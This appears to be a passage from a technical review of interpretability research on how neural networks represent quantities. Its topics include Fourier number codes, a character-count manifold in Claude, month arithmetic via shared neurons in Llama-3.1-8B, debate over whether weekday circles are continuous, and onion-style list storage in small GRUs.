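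### Probes with waves built in

If numbers have this format, a probe that assumes it should read them much better. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) tested this on the vectors that models learn for the tokens 0 to 999. An ordinary classifier can't be tested fairly on these vectors because there is only one per number. If the vector for 43 is kept out of training to use as a test, the classifier can't learn weights for the answer "43".

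Their probe computes the score of the answer $n$ as

$$\mathrm{score}_n(x) = (W_{\mathrm{out}}\,s_n)^\top (W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x),$$

where $x$ is the number's vector and $s_n$ is a fixed list of sines and cosines of $n$. The matrices are the same for every number, so once the probe has learned them from other numbers, it can also recognise 43. On numbers left out of training, it was almost perfect for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried. Probes that assumed a straight line, a logarithm or binary digits all did worse. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the numbers, accuracy was zero, so the probe could not find waves wherever it liked.

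OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its number vectors show little sign of waves and the probe decoded them poorly, yet the model got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong. It must either represent numbers some other way or turn them into waves later on. A probe built for one format can't reveal which other format a model uses, and Kadlčík and colleagues list this as a limitation.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended the method to later layers and to numbers in ordinary sentences. Their stricter version, which gives each coordinate a single sine wave, was more than 90 per cent accurate in most layers. For long numbers split across several tokens, the wave probe recovered the preceding group of digits from the last token's activation 99 per cent of the time. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates activations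 into predicted words, recovered them at most 50 per cent of the time, so someone using only that tool would have concluded that the model had lost much of the number.

### When waves are useless

A Fourier transform of a model's number vectors shows tall spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that these spikes don't imply that the model can tell numbers apart by their last digit. It names the 2024 study on Fourier features, whose four authors all worked on this paper too, among those that drew that inference.

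Suppose a network stores each number below 100 as one coordinate, its units digit plus seven times its tens digit. On average, the coordinate rises by one from each units digit to the next, which is enough to produce a spike at period 10. But 7 and 10 both have the coordinate 7, so no probe can determine from it which number ends in 0. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that a linear probe can read the remainder after division by $T$ only if there is a spike, but that no spike, however large, guarantees that it can.

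This happens in real networks. Researchers trained several designs on the same ten billion tokens of text and scored linear probes on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For the last digit, the transformer scored 85 and a newer kind of recurrent network scored 78. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a larger spike than the transformer but scored no better than chance. When the researchers gave the LSTM a residual stream like a transformer's, it also learned a usable code. The spikes appear even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people favour round numbers.

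The training text also matters. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, the transformer's spikes remained but its probe score fell to chance. When they swapped number sequences between texts, so that numbers no longer matched the words around them, the score dropped from 85 to 29.

Models trained only on addition developed usable codes for periods 2, 5 and 10 when numbers were spread over several tokens, but not when every number was a single token. Training on sums in base 15 gave periods 3, 5 and 15 instead.

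Fu and colleagues' results weaken the case for models in which researchers have only looked at the spectrum. They don't affect the filtering experiments on GPT-2-XL or the patching experiments on GPT-J, which don't rely on spikes alone.

### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a number that never appears in the text, the count of characters so far in a line, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, needs this count when it continues text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum" with a full stop, would add ten characters including the space, so the model should start a new line.

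The researchers first tried probes and activation patching but made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the token's position and the line width. They then used a dictionary of ten million entries from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. On the last word of the example, one entry responded to counts of about 35 to 55 and another to counts of about 45 to 65. A wider search found ten such entries, which together covered counts up to 150.

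At most counts, two neighbouring entries were active at once, with one fading as the other grew. This suggested that the entries were pieces of something continuous. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variation, and in the space of those components the averages formed a single twisting curve. Activations rebuilt from the ten entries followed the curve closely. The curve is a representation manifold with one dimension, for the count, that bends through six-dimensional space.

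A linear regression could have hidden the curve, because it predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 and so seemed to strongly support a single direction. The height of a spiral staircase also rises steadily, and a regression would find only the height. To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the average for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions. This was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

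To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at earlier newline tokens on a similar curve. Attention heads do this by multiplying the current activation and the earlier one by two matrices and taking the dot product. A simplified version with circles shows how it works. Put the count $i$ at the angle $ci$ and the width $k$ at $ck$, for some constant $c$. If the head's matrices turn the count forward by $\varepsilon$ steps, the dot product is

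$$\cos\big(c\,(i + \varepsilon - k)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. The same head therefore works for every line width. With a code along a single line, the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

The heads in Claude behave much like this. Before a head applies its matrices, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards they line up almost perfectly, with an offset. One head can't separate all the cases, because its output is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together.

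The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers computed such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91 per cent of the time.

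In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Llama-3.1-8B by training it to bring its representations of character counts closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. Copying sharpened representations into the original model didn't reproduce the gains from training, so the training must have changed something besides the representations it targeted.

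## Does the model use the weekday circle, and is anything stored between the days?

When Engels and colleagues moved the starting day to another point on its circle, the models' answers changed to match. This doesn't show how the models did the arithmetic. To find the day two days after Monday, a model might rotate Monday's point two sevenths of the way around the circle, or it might identify the day from the circle and calculate the answer another way. It was also unclear whether the stretch of circle between Monday and Tuesday represents anything, such as Monday night.

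### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, followed the arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They asked it about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock. For "What month is six months after August?", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February:

1. At the word "August", the activation lies on the circle of months.
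2. Attention copies "six" to the last token of the prompt at about layer 15. The month arrives there by layer 18.
3. The MLP in layer 18 combines the two into 14, using the Fourier features that the model also uses for ordinary sums.
4. Later layers turn 14 into February. Probes find a circle for the answer at the last token only from layers 22 to 25.

The Fourier features have periods that suit decimal numbers, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. None has the period 12. These are the angles that such a code assigns to the numbers in the example:

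| Period | August (8) | Six (6) | Sum (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° |

In each row, the last angle is the sum of the other two, after removing full turns. On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 would be the same point. On a circle with period 10, they are 72 degrees apart, so an experiment can test whether the model has already reduced 14 to 2.

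### Moving a sum from one prompt to another

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find subspaces at the last token for the month, the offset and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month's subspace between two prompts changed the answer as predicted in 93 per cent of test cases. Just after the MLP, swapping the month's subspace worked about 80 percentage points less often, while swapping the answer's subspace worked 85 per cent of the time. The same change occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate.

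The researchers then copied activations from calendar questions into plain sums. If the model answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8, copying the activation from that question into an unrelated sum should make it answer 14. These swaps produced either the predicted number or a number exactly 100 too high in more than 60 per cent of cases. They never made the model answer with a month. The extra 100 may arise because calendar questions involve only small totals, which don't require the model to represent the hundreds.

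Questions with the totals 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but their activations produced different numbers when swapped into an addition question. Both totals have the same position on the circle of months, so that position could not explain the difference. Swaps in the other direction also worked. For example, the activation from "6+8=" made a question about months produce February. For all three kinds of calendar question, at least 40 per cent of these swaps gave the predicted answer, and for months the rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

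The swaps also explain many of the model's mistakes. October is month 10, so twenty months later is month 30, which is June. When researchers copied activations from months questions that Llama had answered wrongly into plain sums, the model gave the correct total in 63 per cent of interventions. In those cases, Llama had added correctly in the original question but failed to convert the total into a month.

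Llama's accuracy fits this explanation. With offsets of up to two years, it answered every months question correctly if the total was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of the others. A rotation by four months is the same operation whether it starts at January or November, so a model that worked by rotation should answer both equally well. However, this evidence depends on the prompt and the model. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version, missed only one months question with the wording that Engels and colleagues used, although more than half of the questions went past December.

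### Twenty-eight neurons

Very few neurons in layer 18 write strongly into the subspace that holds the total. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 from the plain sums, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's MLP neurons. The neurons important for months and weekdays were all among them, as were all but one of those for hours. The researchers then switched off either these neurons or all the others in that MLP:

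| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Months, up to 12 months ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Hours, up to 24 hours ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |

Each neuron's activity rises and falls with the total, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes into the plane for that period. A neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of its input, which helps it combine two numbers. In one example, the first reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is high when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The product therefore picks out cases such as six hours after 15:00, where the total, 21, also leaves a remainder of 1. Together, several neurons with the same period produce an arrow that points in roughly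 the correct direction.

Two of the neurons deal only with whether the total is odd or even. When the researchers switched them off, probability moved from the correct answer to the answers next to it. Short periods play the same role in ordinary addition.

The researchers also trained Fourier probes on plain sums and used them to edit calendar questions. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The edits worked on average, but only after the researchers made the new coordinates ten times as large as the originals. They mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Later layers must also use something these edits don't change.

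Weekdays gave the least consistent results. The swaps into plain sums gave consistent totals only if Monday counted as 5, while the Fourier edits worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to understand how Llama numbers the days. The drop from 92 to 41 per cent is good evidence that the shared neurons matter for weekdays, but the evidence for the account of the steps is much stronger for months.

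### What the earlier edits changed

Engels and colleagues edited the circle at the word for the starting day, before attention copied the day to the end of the prompt. Those edits could change the answer even if the model used decimal addition, just as moving a clock's hour hand would change the result for someone who reads the hour and then adds six on paper.

*Shape Happens* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with the same limitation. Adding noise to the subspaces in which models arrange months and other expressions of time lowered accuracy from 81 to 45 per cent, while adding noise to random subspaces changed it by about half a percentage point. The models therefore depend on the information in those subspaces, but the experiment doesn't show whether they rotate a point or only read it.

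Engels and colleagues had suggested that Mistral's MLPs might produce the late circle for the answer by adding angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total appears first and the circle appears several layers later, so the circle may instead be part of converting a total such as 14 into February. How the model makes that conversion is unknown, and Feucht and colleagues left the question for later work.

The absence of a circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than the swaps. Feucht and colleagues looked for circles in the first five principal components of the activations. Other variation could hide a circle there, as it at first hid the answer's circle in Mistral. The different outputs for totals of 3 and 15 don't have this problem.

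It is also uncertain whether Mistral uses the same method. It missed six of the 66 months questions that stayed within the year, including "four months after January", and 13 of the 78 that went past December. That gap is much smaller than Llama-3.1-8B's, which suggests that Mistral's main trouble was not converting totals above 12. Feucht and colleagues make no claim about models other than Llama, and they tested only forward steps, so even Llama may handle "four months before July" differently.

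### The case for a continuous circle

The positions between the days could mean something whether or not the model adds on the circle. Engels and colleagues interpreted Mistral's shifts for "very early" and "very late on Monday" as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took activations from layer 28, close to the output. They averaged the activations for each answer, which gave seven points, and fitted a closed spline to them, a smooth curve that passes through or near each point. The fitting method, not the data, determines the course of the curve between the points.

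The researchers did the same for the model's outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured the distance between two such lists $p$ and $q$ as

$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big\lVert \sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q} \big\rVert,$$

where the square roots apply to each probability separately. The outputs also formed a loop in calendar order, because the model gave most of the leftover probability to the days next to its answer. Distances along the two loops matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99. For straight-line distances between the activations, it was 0.89.

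To steer the model from one day to another, the researchers replaced its activation with 50 successive points on a path. Along the spline from Monday to Thursday, probability moved steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, which cuts across the inside of the loop, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. The spline also kept the outputs closer to those the model produces without intervention. The researchers' measure of total deviation along the path was 0.34 for the spline and 0.93 for the straight line.

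They then reversed the procedure, choosing a path along the loop of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the spline better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 compared with 0.42. This is good evidence that the arrangement of the days affects the output, and that steering between them should follow the loop.

It is weaker evidence about what lies between the days. The model can answer only with the name of a day, so the output halfway between Monday and Tuesday is some probability for each. Those probabilities could come from a representation of Monday night, from uncertainty between the two days, or from an artificial activation that the last few layers turn into a mixture. Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers worked on both this study and the one on addition, describes the outputs as seven clusters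 in a rough circle. The researchers fitted the continuous path to those clusters.

### Seven quiet zones

In *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested what they call the continuous manifold assumption, that the points between the days correspond to meaningful values. If it holds, some ordinary inputs should produce activations between the days, and moving an activation there should change the output in a way that fits an intermediate value.

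They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", averaged the activations for each day and fitted a spline through the seven averages, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. But they steered at the weekday's own token in layer 2 and measured the effect much later, at the full stop in layer 28. To measure how strongly the later activation responds to small changes, they computed

$$J = \frac{\partial h_{\text{late}}}{\partial h_{\text{early}}}, \qquad \lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}.$$

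Each entry $J_{ij}$ measures how much one number in the later activation changes when one number in the earlier activation changes, and the norm combines these entries into a single measure of sensitivity. Earlier studies had found that activations from real inputs often lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect, while the model tends to be more sensitive to changes in artificial activations. If nothing meaningful lies between the days, the model should therefore be less sensitive at the seven days than between them.

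The measurements showed this pattern. When the researchers moved around the ring at a constant speed, the later activation hardly changed near a day and then changed quickly on the way to the next. They also measured sensitivity inside and outside the ring, from its centre to 1.6 times its radius. The seven zones of low sensitivity continued outwards from the ring along straight lines, like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the model was between the days than at them:

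| Model | Movement along the ring | All directions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large for movement along the ring but modest when all directions are included. In GPT-2 XL, it appears only along the ring. The zones are therefore clearest in the direction that changes one day into another.

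The day names account for only part of the pattern. Each day has its own word, and the model's scores for these words vary strongly around the ring, even when a day is very unlikely to come next. This variation could produce the pattern, so Gupta and colleagues removed the day names from the output and repeated the measurement. The pattern became weaker but kept its seven peaks.

### Looking for something between the days

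Time of day is the natural candidate for something stored between the days. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" for 22 different hours. The plane of the weekday circle contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours. Within that plane, early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported for Mistral. These shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

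If the angle represented time and noon were at the day's own point, midnight would lie halfway to the neighbouring day, at least 22 degrees away. The observed shifts are much smaller. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

To test whether the model used the small shifts, the researchers gave it unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour it predicted. Moving the activation along the ring, up to halfway to the next or previous day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made edits of the same size along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, after removing the part of it that ran along the ring. Those edits moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Llama therefore represents the time of day, but along a direction almost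 unrelated to the circle.

These results undermine the main evidence that the circle represents continuous time, but they come from a different model, and Mistral might behave differently.

A point between two days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. This would fit well with the smooth changes in probability that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the days and how strongly the sentence favoured one of them. They read the activation at the final full stop.

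As the two days became more equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the circle. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than in sentences that made the day certain. Their angle stayed about as close to the nearest spoke as before. When the other day was more likely, most activations lay on that day's spoke, further out the more likely that day became. So the angle gives one candidate day, and the distance from the centre reflects how certain that day is.

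Gupta and colleagues looked at individual activations because averages can hide separate groups. If half the activations for "Monday or Wednesday" lie near Monday and half near Wednesday, their average has the angle of Tuesday, which no sentence mentioned. They found two groups, with little in between. They repeated the test with odds, percentages and other wordings, and found the same pattern for days two or three apart. For neighbouring days, the two groups overlapped too much to separate cleanly. Those pairs would have been the most direct test of whether the model represents uncertainty with points between one day and the next.

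These tests cover only the meanings that the researchers thought of. To search more widely, they collected almost 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in the name of a day. The activations at first seemed to fill the gaps between days, because those for a single day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days.

Most of this spread came from the preceding text. The researchers replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift that the context gives to all seven days alike, but would not remove a rotation around the circle. The spread fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. Different contexts had shifted the whole circle without rotating it much.

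### Why steering near the output looks smooth

Wurgaft and colleagues saw smooth changes and Gupta and colleagues saw steps, partly because they intervened at different places. Suppose that the score for Monday minus the score for Tuesday falls steadily from 2 to −2 along a path, and that no other answer matters. Monday's probability is then

$$P(\text{Monday}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the scores. If the activation is close to the output, $d$ goes directly into this formula. If the path is in an early layer, the layers in between may enlarge the difference first. The last column shows the result if they multiply it by five:

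| Position on the path | Difference $d$ | Monday, close to the output | Monday, after multiplication by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 88% | over 99% |
| One quarter | 1 | 73% | 99% |
| Halfway | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Three quarters | −1 | 27% | 1% |
| Tuesday | −2 | 12% | under 1% |

The same path now produces a step. Real layers do something more complicated than multiplying by five, but Gupta and colleagues found this kind of difference with Wurgaft and colleagues' prompts. Steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 produced steps, while steering at the end of the prompt in layer 28 produced smooth changes. The steps also became sharper with more layers between the edit and the measurement.

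The token in the question carries the starting day, and the end of the prompt carries the answer. Steering the starting day gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but this fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the answer never worked before layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues located the addition. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments change the output directly, and that they have yet to test intermediate steps of a calculation.

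Steps alone don't prove that the early representation is discrete. Later layers could turn a continuous position into a choice between seven days, just as a thermostat measures a continuous temperature but switches the heating on at one point. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by using sentences after which the model was unlikely to name a day, but they couldn't rule it out. The experiments on time, uncertainty and natural text are therefore needed to support the claim that there are seven separate states.

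### What remains open

Gupta and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why plateaus arise, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that real inputs produce. They add that the spline may take the wrong route between two days. The model could have a continuous path that bends through other dimensions, and the high sensitivity would then show only that the spline had left that path. Their measurements inside and outside the ring make this less likely, but cover only one surface in a space with thousands of dimensions. They reply that the objection would still matter for anyone who steers along a fitted curve, because the curve may pass through activations that are meaningless to the model.

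The researchers who proposed the continuous reading do not seem to have published a reply as of early December 2026. Joshua Engels and Eric Michaud, who helped discover the circle, and Thomas Fel, who worked on manifold steering, commented on a draft of the October study.

Earlier work found that words such as "weekend" and "winter", which the October study didn't test, lay between neighbouring days or months in Mistral. A gap therefore need not be empty. But "weekend" could be an eighth separate state that happens to lie between two others, so one word there doesn't show that the whole stretch between them has a meaning.

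Weekdays also have only seven values, which makes separate states more likely than they would be for something like colour. Wurgaft and colleagues tried their method on a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, where the car's position is continuous. As they moved along the fitted curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they instead followed a straight line between the same two activations, the car blurred and then jumped to the end.

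*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) examines models that process both images and text, using image sequences that gradually change from yellow to red, from a line to a square, or from a standing man to a lying one. The activations for the intermediate images lay along a straight line between the two ends, with orange between yellow and red, although training on language could have forced the images into a few separate categories. This result doesn't show whether the models use the positions in between. To show that they do, an edit along the line would have to make a model output "orange".

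## How can a recurrent network store a list by magnitude?

Researchers could read discs, weekdays and digits from an activation in a single step once they had the right labels or kind of probe. But the smallest recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained store lists so that the items can be read only one at a time, in order.

### The network and its task

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state. The networks in this study were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update the state by

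$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is new content that the network computes from the current token and the old state, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The update gate $z_t$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry, or channel, of the state. A value of 1 replaces the channel's old content, and a value of 0 leaves it unchanged. The researchers chose GRUs over the more widely used LSTMs because an LSTM has two state vectors to edit. They also wanted to learn about state-space models, a newer recurrent design meant to be an alternative to transformers that needs less computation.

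Each list had one to nine tokens, chosen at random from 30 symbols. After a marker, the network had to repeat the list, and each token it produced became its next input. This feedback was essential to the format. The networks trained on a million lists and were tested on 5,000 new ones. A million random lists include practically every list of one, two or three tokens, so almost all the test lists must have had at least four tokens.

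The researchers trained networks with six state sizes, from 48 to 1,024 channels, and all of them learned the task.

### Looking for a place for each token

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position in the list to have its own linear subspace. Their variant of distributed alignment search (DAS) assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. The first position can therefore have more coordinates than the ninth, which many lists don't reach.

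When swapping these subspaces failed for most sizes, the researchers tried pairs of neighbouring tokens. The list "b d a c" contains the pairs "bd", "da" and "ac". Pairs are convenient when each output becomes the next input, because a network that has just produced "d" can find the pair that starts with "d" and produce its second token. This lookup is not enough for a list such as "b d b c", since two of its pairs start with "b". To change one token in the middle of a list, they had to swap both pairs that contain it.

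The table shows how often each edit produced the right output, averaged over five training runs. The last column is for a third hypothesis, in which each position has its own scale.

| State size | Lists repeated correctly | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scale per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
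| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The two largest networks have a subspace for each position. Their perfect scores for pairs are not separate evidence that they store pairs, because swapping two neighbouring pairs will always work if swapping single positions does. The network with 256 channels seems to store pairs. In the network with 128 channels, swapping the subspaces for single positions worked only 1 per cent of the time, so it is closer to the small networks, although the paper's introduction counts it among those with a subspace for each position.

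DAS might have been too weak to find small subspaces. To check this, the researchers trained new networks that received a blank token at every step of the repetition instead of their own last output. With 64 channels, swapping pairs in these networks worked 95 per cent of the time. DAS can therefore find subspaces in a state of that size when they exist, so its failure on the original small networks needs another explanation.

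### Gates that close slowly

Plots of the update gates as the networks read a list provided the clue. In the network with 1,024 channels, the gates close sharply, some after the first token, some after the second, and so on. Each group of channels then keeps what it held when its gates closed, so each position has its own part of the state. In the network with 64 channels, all the gates close together and gradually.

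Suppose that every gate is at 1 for the first token, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. If $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are the new contents for the three tokens, the update rule gives

$$h_3 = 0.891\,u_1 + 0.099\,u_2 + 0.01\,u_3.$$

All three tokens are now in the same channels, each about a tenth the size of the one before. Gates that stayed at 0.9 would instead produce $0.009\,u_1 + 0.09\,u_2 + 0.9\,u_3$, with the latest token largest. That would suit a network that had to repeat the list backwards.

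### Reading from the largest to the smallest

To see how a network could recover the list, take a state with only two channels and four possible tokens: a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0) and d = (0, −1). The list "a b c" becomes

$$1a + 0.1b + 0.01c = (0.99,\ 0.1).$$

The reader finds the token whose direction is closest to the state, subtracts that token at the scale for its position, and repeats:

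| Position | State | Closest token | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.99, 0.1) | a | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.01, 0.1) | b | (0, 0.1) |
| 3 | (−0.01, 0) | c | (−0.01, 0) |

This encoding can also store repeated tokens. The list "a b b" becomes (1, 0.11) because b is added twice, at 0.1 and at 0.01. After subtracting a, the reader finds b and subtracts (0, 0.1). This leaves (0, 0.01), which is the second b.

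Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. A token has the same direction wherever it appears in the list, and its magnitude encodes its position. The GRU's output layer picks the dominant token, and the network then uses the feedback to determine what to remove. A separate direction for every combination of 30 tokens and nine positions would require 270 directions, but the state has only 64 channels.

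The researchers also built a toy network in which each scale is 0.4 times the one before. The factor must be below one half so that all the later tokens together can't outweigh the current one. With 0.4, they add up to at most two thirds of it (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 and so on). The toy network learned only its token vectors and its output layer, and all five trained versions repeated every test list correctly. This shows that the format can work, but not that GRUs use it.

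The GRUs learned such codes easily even in bf16, a 16-bit number format whose rounding should limit the length of the list. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, but bf16 has steps of about 0.004 just below 1, so a single channel would lose that token. The researchers suggest that many channels hold the same information, so that together they can preserve tokens that a single channel would lose.

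### Changing one token

Replacing a token in the onion requires adding the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by the scale for that position. In the example, changing b to d in the second position adds 0.1(d − b) = (0, −0.2). The state (0.99, 0.1) becomes (0.99, −0.1), which decodes to "a d c" by the same procedure.

For the GRUs, the researchers had to learn the token vectors and the scales. To replace token $i_j$ at position $j$ with $\hat{i}_j$, they computed

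$$h' = h + s_j\odot\big(E[\hat{i}_j] - E[i_j]\big), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^j + \beta j + b,$$

where $E$ contains one learned vector for each token, and $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ each contain one learned number for each channel. The main part of the scale is $\gamma^j$, which shrinks by a constant factor from one position to the next when $\gamma$ is less than 1. The GRU itself stayed fixed while these numbers were learned.

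With 64 channels, the edit worked 87 per cent of the time. As a control, the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could no longer shrink with position, and accuracy fell to 21 per cent. The scale an edit needs therefore depends heavily on the token's position. For 64 channels, the edit learns 2,176 parameters, whereas a table with a separate vector for every token at every position would need 17,280.

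The edit also works on the largest networks, which have subspaces for each position, so its success alone can't establish the format. It works there because each channel can have its own rate of decay. A channel whose scale shrinks quickly mostly affects the early tokens, while one whose scale shrinks slowly also affects later ones. Together, these channels can roughly approximate gates that close sharply one after another. They can't approximate every pattern, and the edit worked only 41 per cent of the time in the 64-channel networks trained without feedback, which seem to store pairs.

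For the small networks, the case for the onion depends on three results together. Swapping subspaces failed, the gates closed in the way the onion requires, and the edit succeeded. Because the decay rates differ, a token's direction may change slightly between positions, so a real network's onion is probably less regular than the toy example's.

### Why most probes fail

A linear probe for b in the second position should output 1 when b is there and 0 otherwise. In the example, b in the second position contributes 0.1b to the state. If the probe outputs 1 for this contribution, it outputs 10 when b is in the first position and 0.1 when b is in the third. No choice of weights can prevent this, because all three contributions have the same direction.

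The researchers trained five kinds of probe on the final state of 64-channel networks. The table shows how often each one recovered the list:

| Probe | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, whole list at once | 1% | 89% |
| Nonlinear, whole list at once | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
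| Subtraction at learned scales | 97% | 96% |

The last probe follows the same steps as the worked example. It uses a small classifier to identify the dominant token, subtracts that token's learned vector at the scale for its position, and applies the classifier again to what remains. The probe performs almost as well as a new GRU with feedback, although its structure is much more specific.

The GRU without feedback also works step by step. It could in principle compute which token it has just produced and remove it, but it recovered only a quarter of the lists. Most of the improvement therefore comes from feeding each token back to the probe after it is read.

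An ideal onion representation determines the whole list, so a large enough nonlinear network could compute the list from it in one pass. Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that a decoder without feedback can't read an onion representation is therefore too strong as a general claim. Their experiments show that the probes they trained didn't learn to read the list in one pass. Someone who had tried only the first two probes might have concluded that the network had lost the list, although the network repeated 97 per cent of lists correctly.

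### What "linear" was supposed to mean

The onion and the weekday circle became counterexamples in a dispute about the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode features as directions. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that had used the term by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. The dispute matters in practice because many of these papers use the hypothesis to justify methods such as linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering without testing it for the features they study.

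When Engels and colleagues first published their work on the circles in May 2024, its title was *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. That July, Chris Olah responded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah had co-written the 2022 paper that popularised the hypothesis, and now admitted that its definition had run two claims together. One was that each feature has a single dimension. The other was that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which Olah spelled out as two rules:

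- **Composition as addition:** when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their separate vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

Olah considered the second claim much more important. Features with several dimensions would require few changes to existing methods, but if features didn't add and scale, it would be "back to the drawing board". Researchers would no longer know, for example, how to interpret a network's weights.

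By these rules, a circle can be linear if each point on it lies on a ray from a common origin, so that moving along the ray changes the intensity and moving around the circle changes the meaning. GPT-2's cone-like arrangement of the days roughly fits this description. Olah added that it would be more natural to treat a feature as a single multidimensional one if it were continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. The later tests on Llama found no such position for midnight, which weakens that reason for treating the week as one feature.

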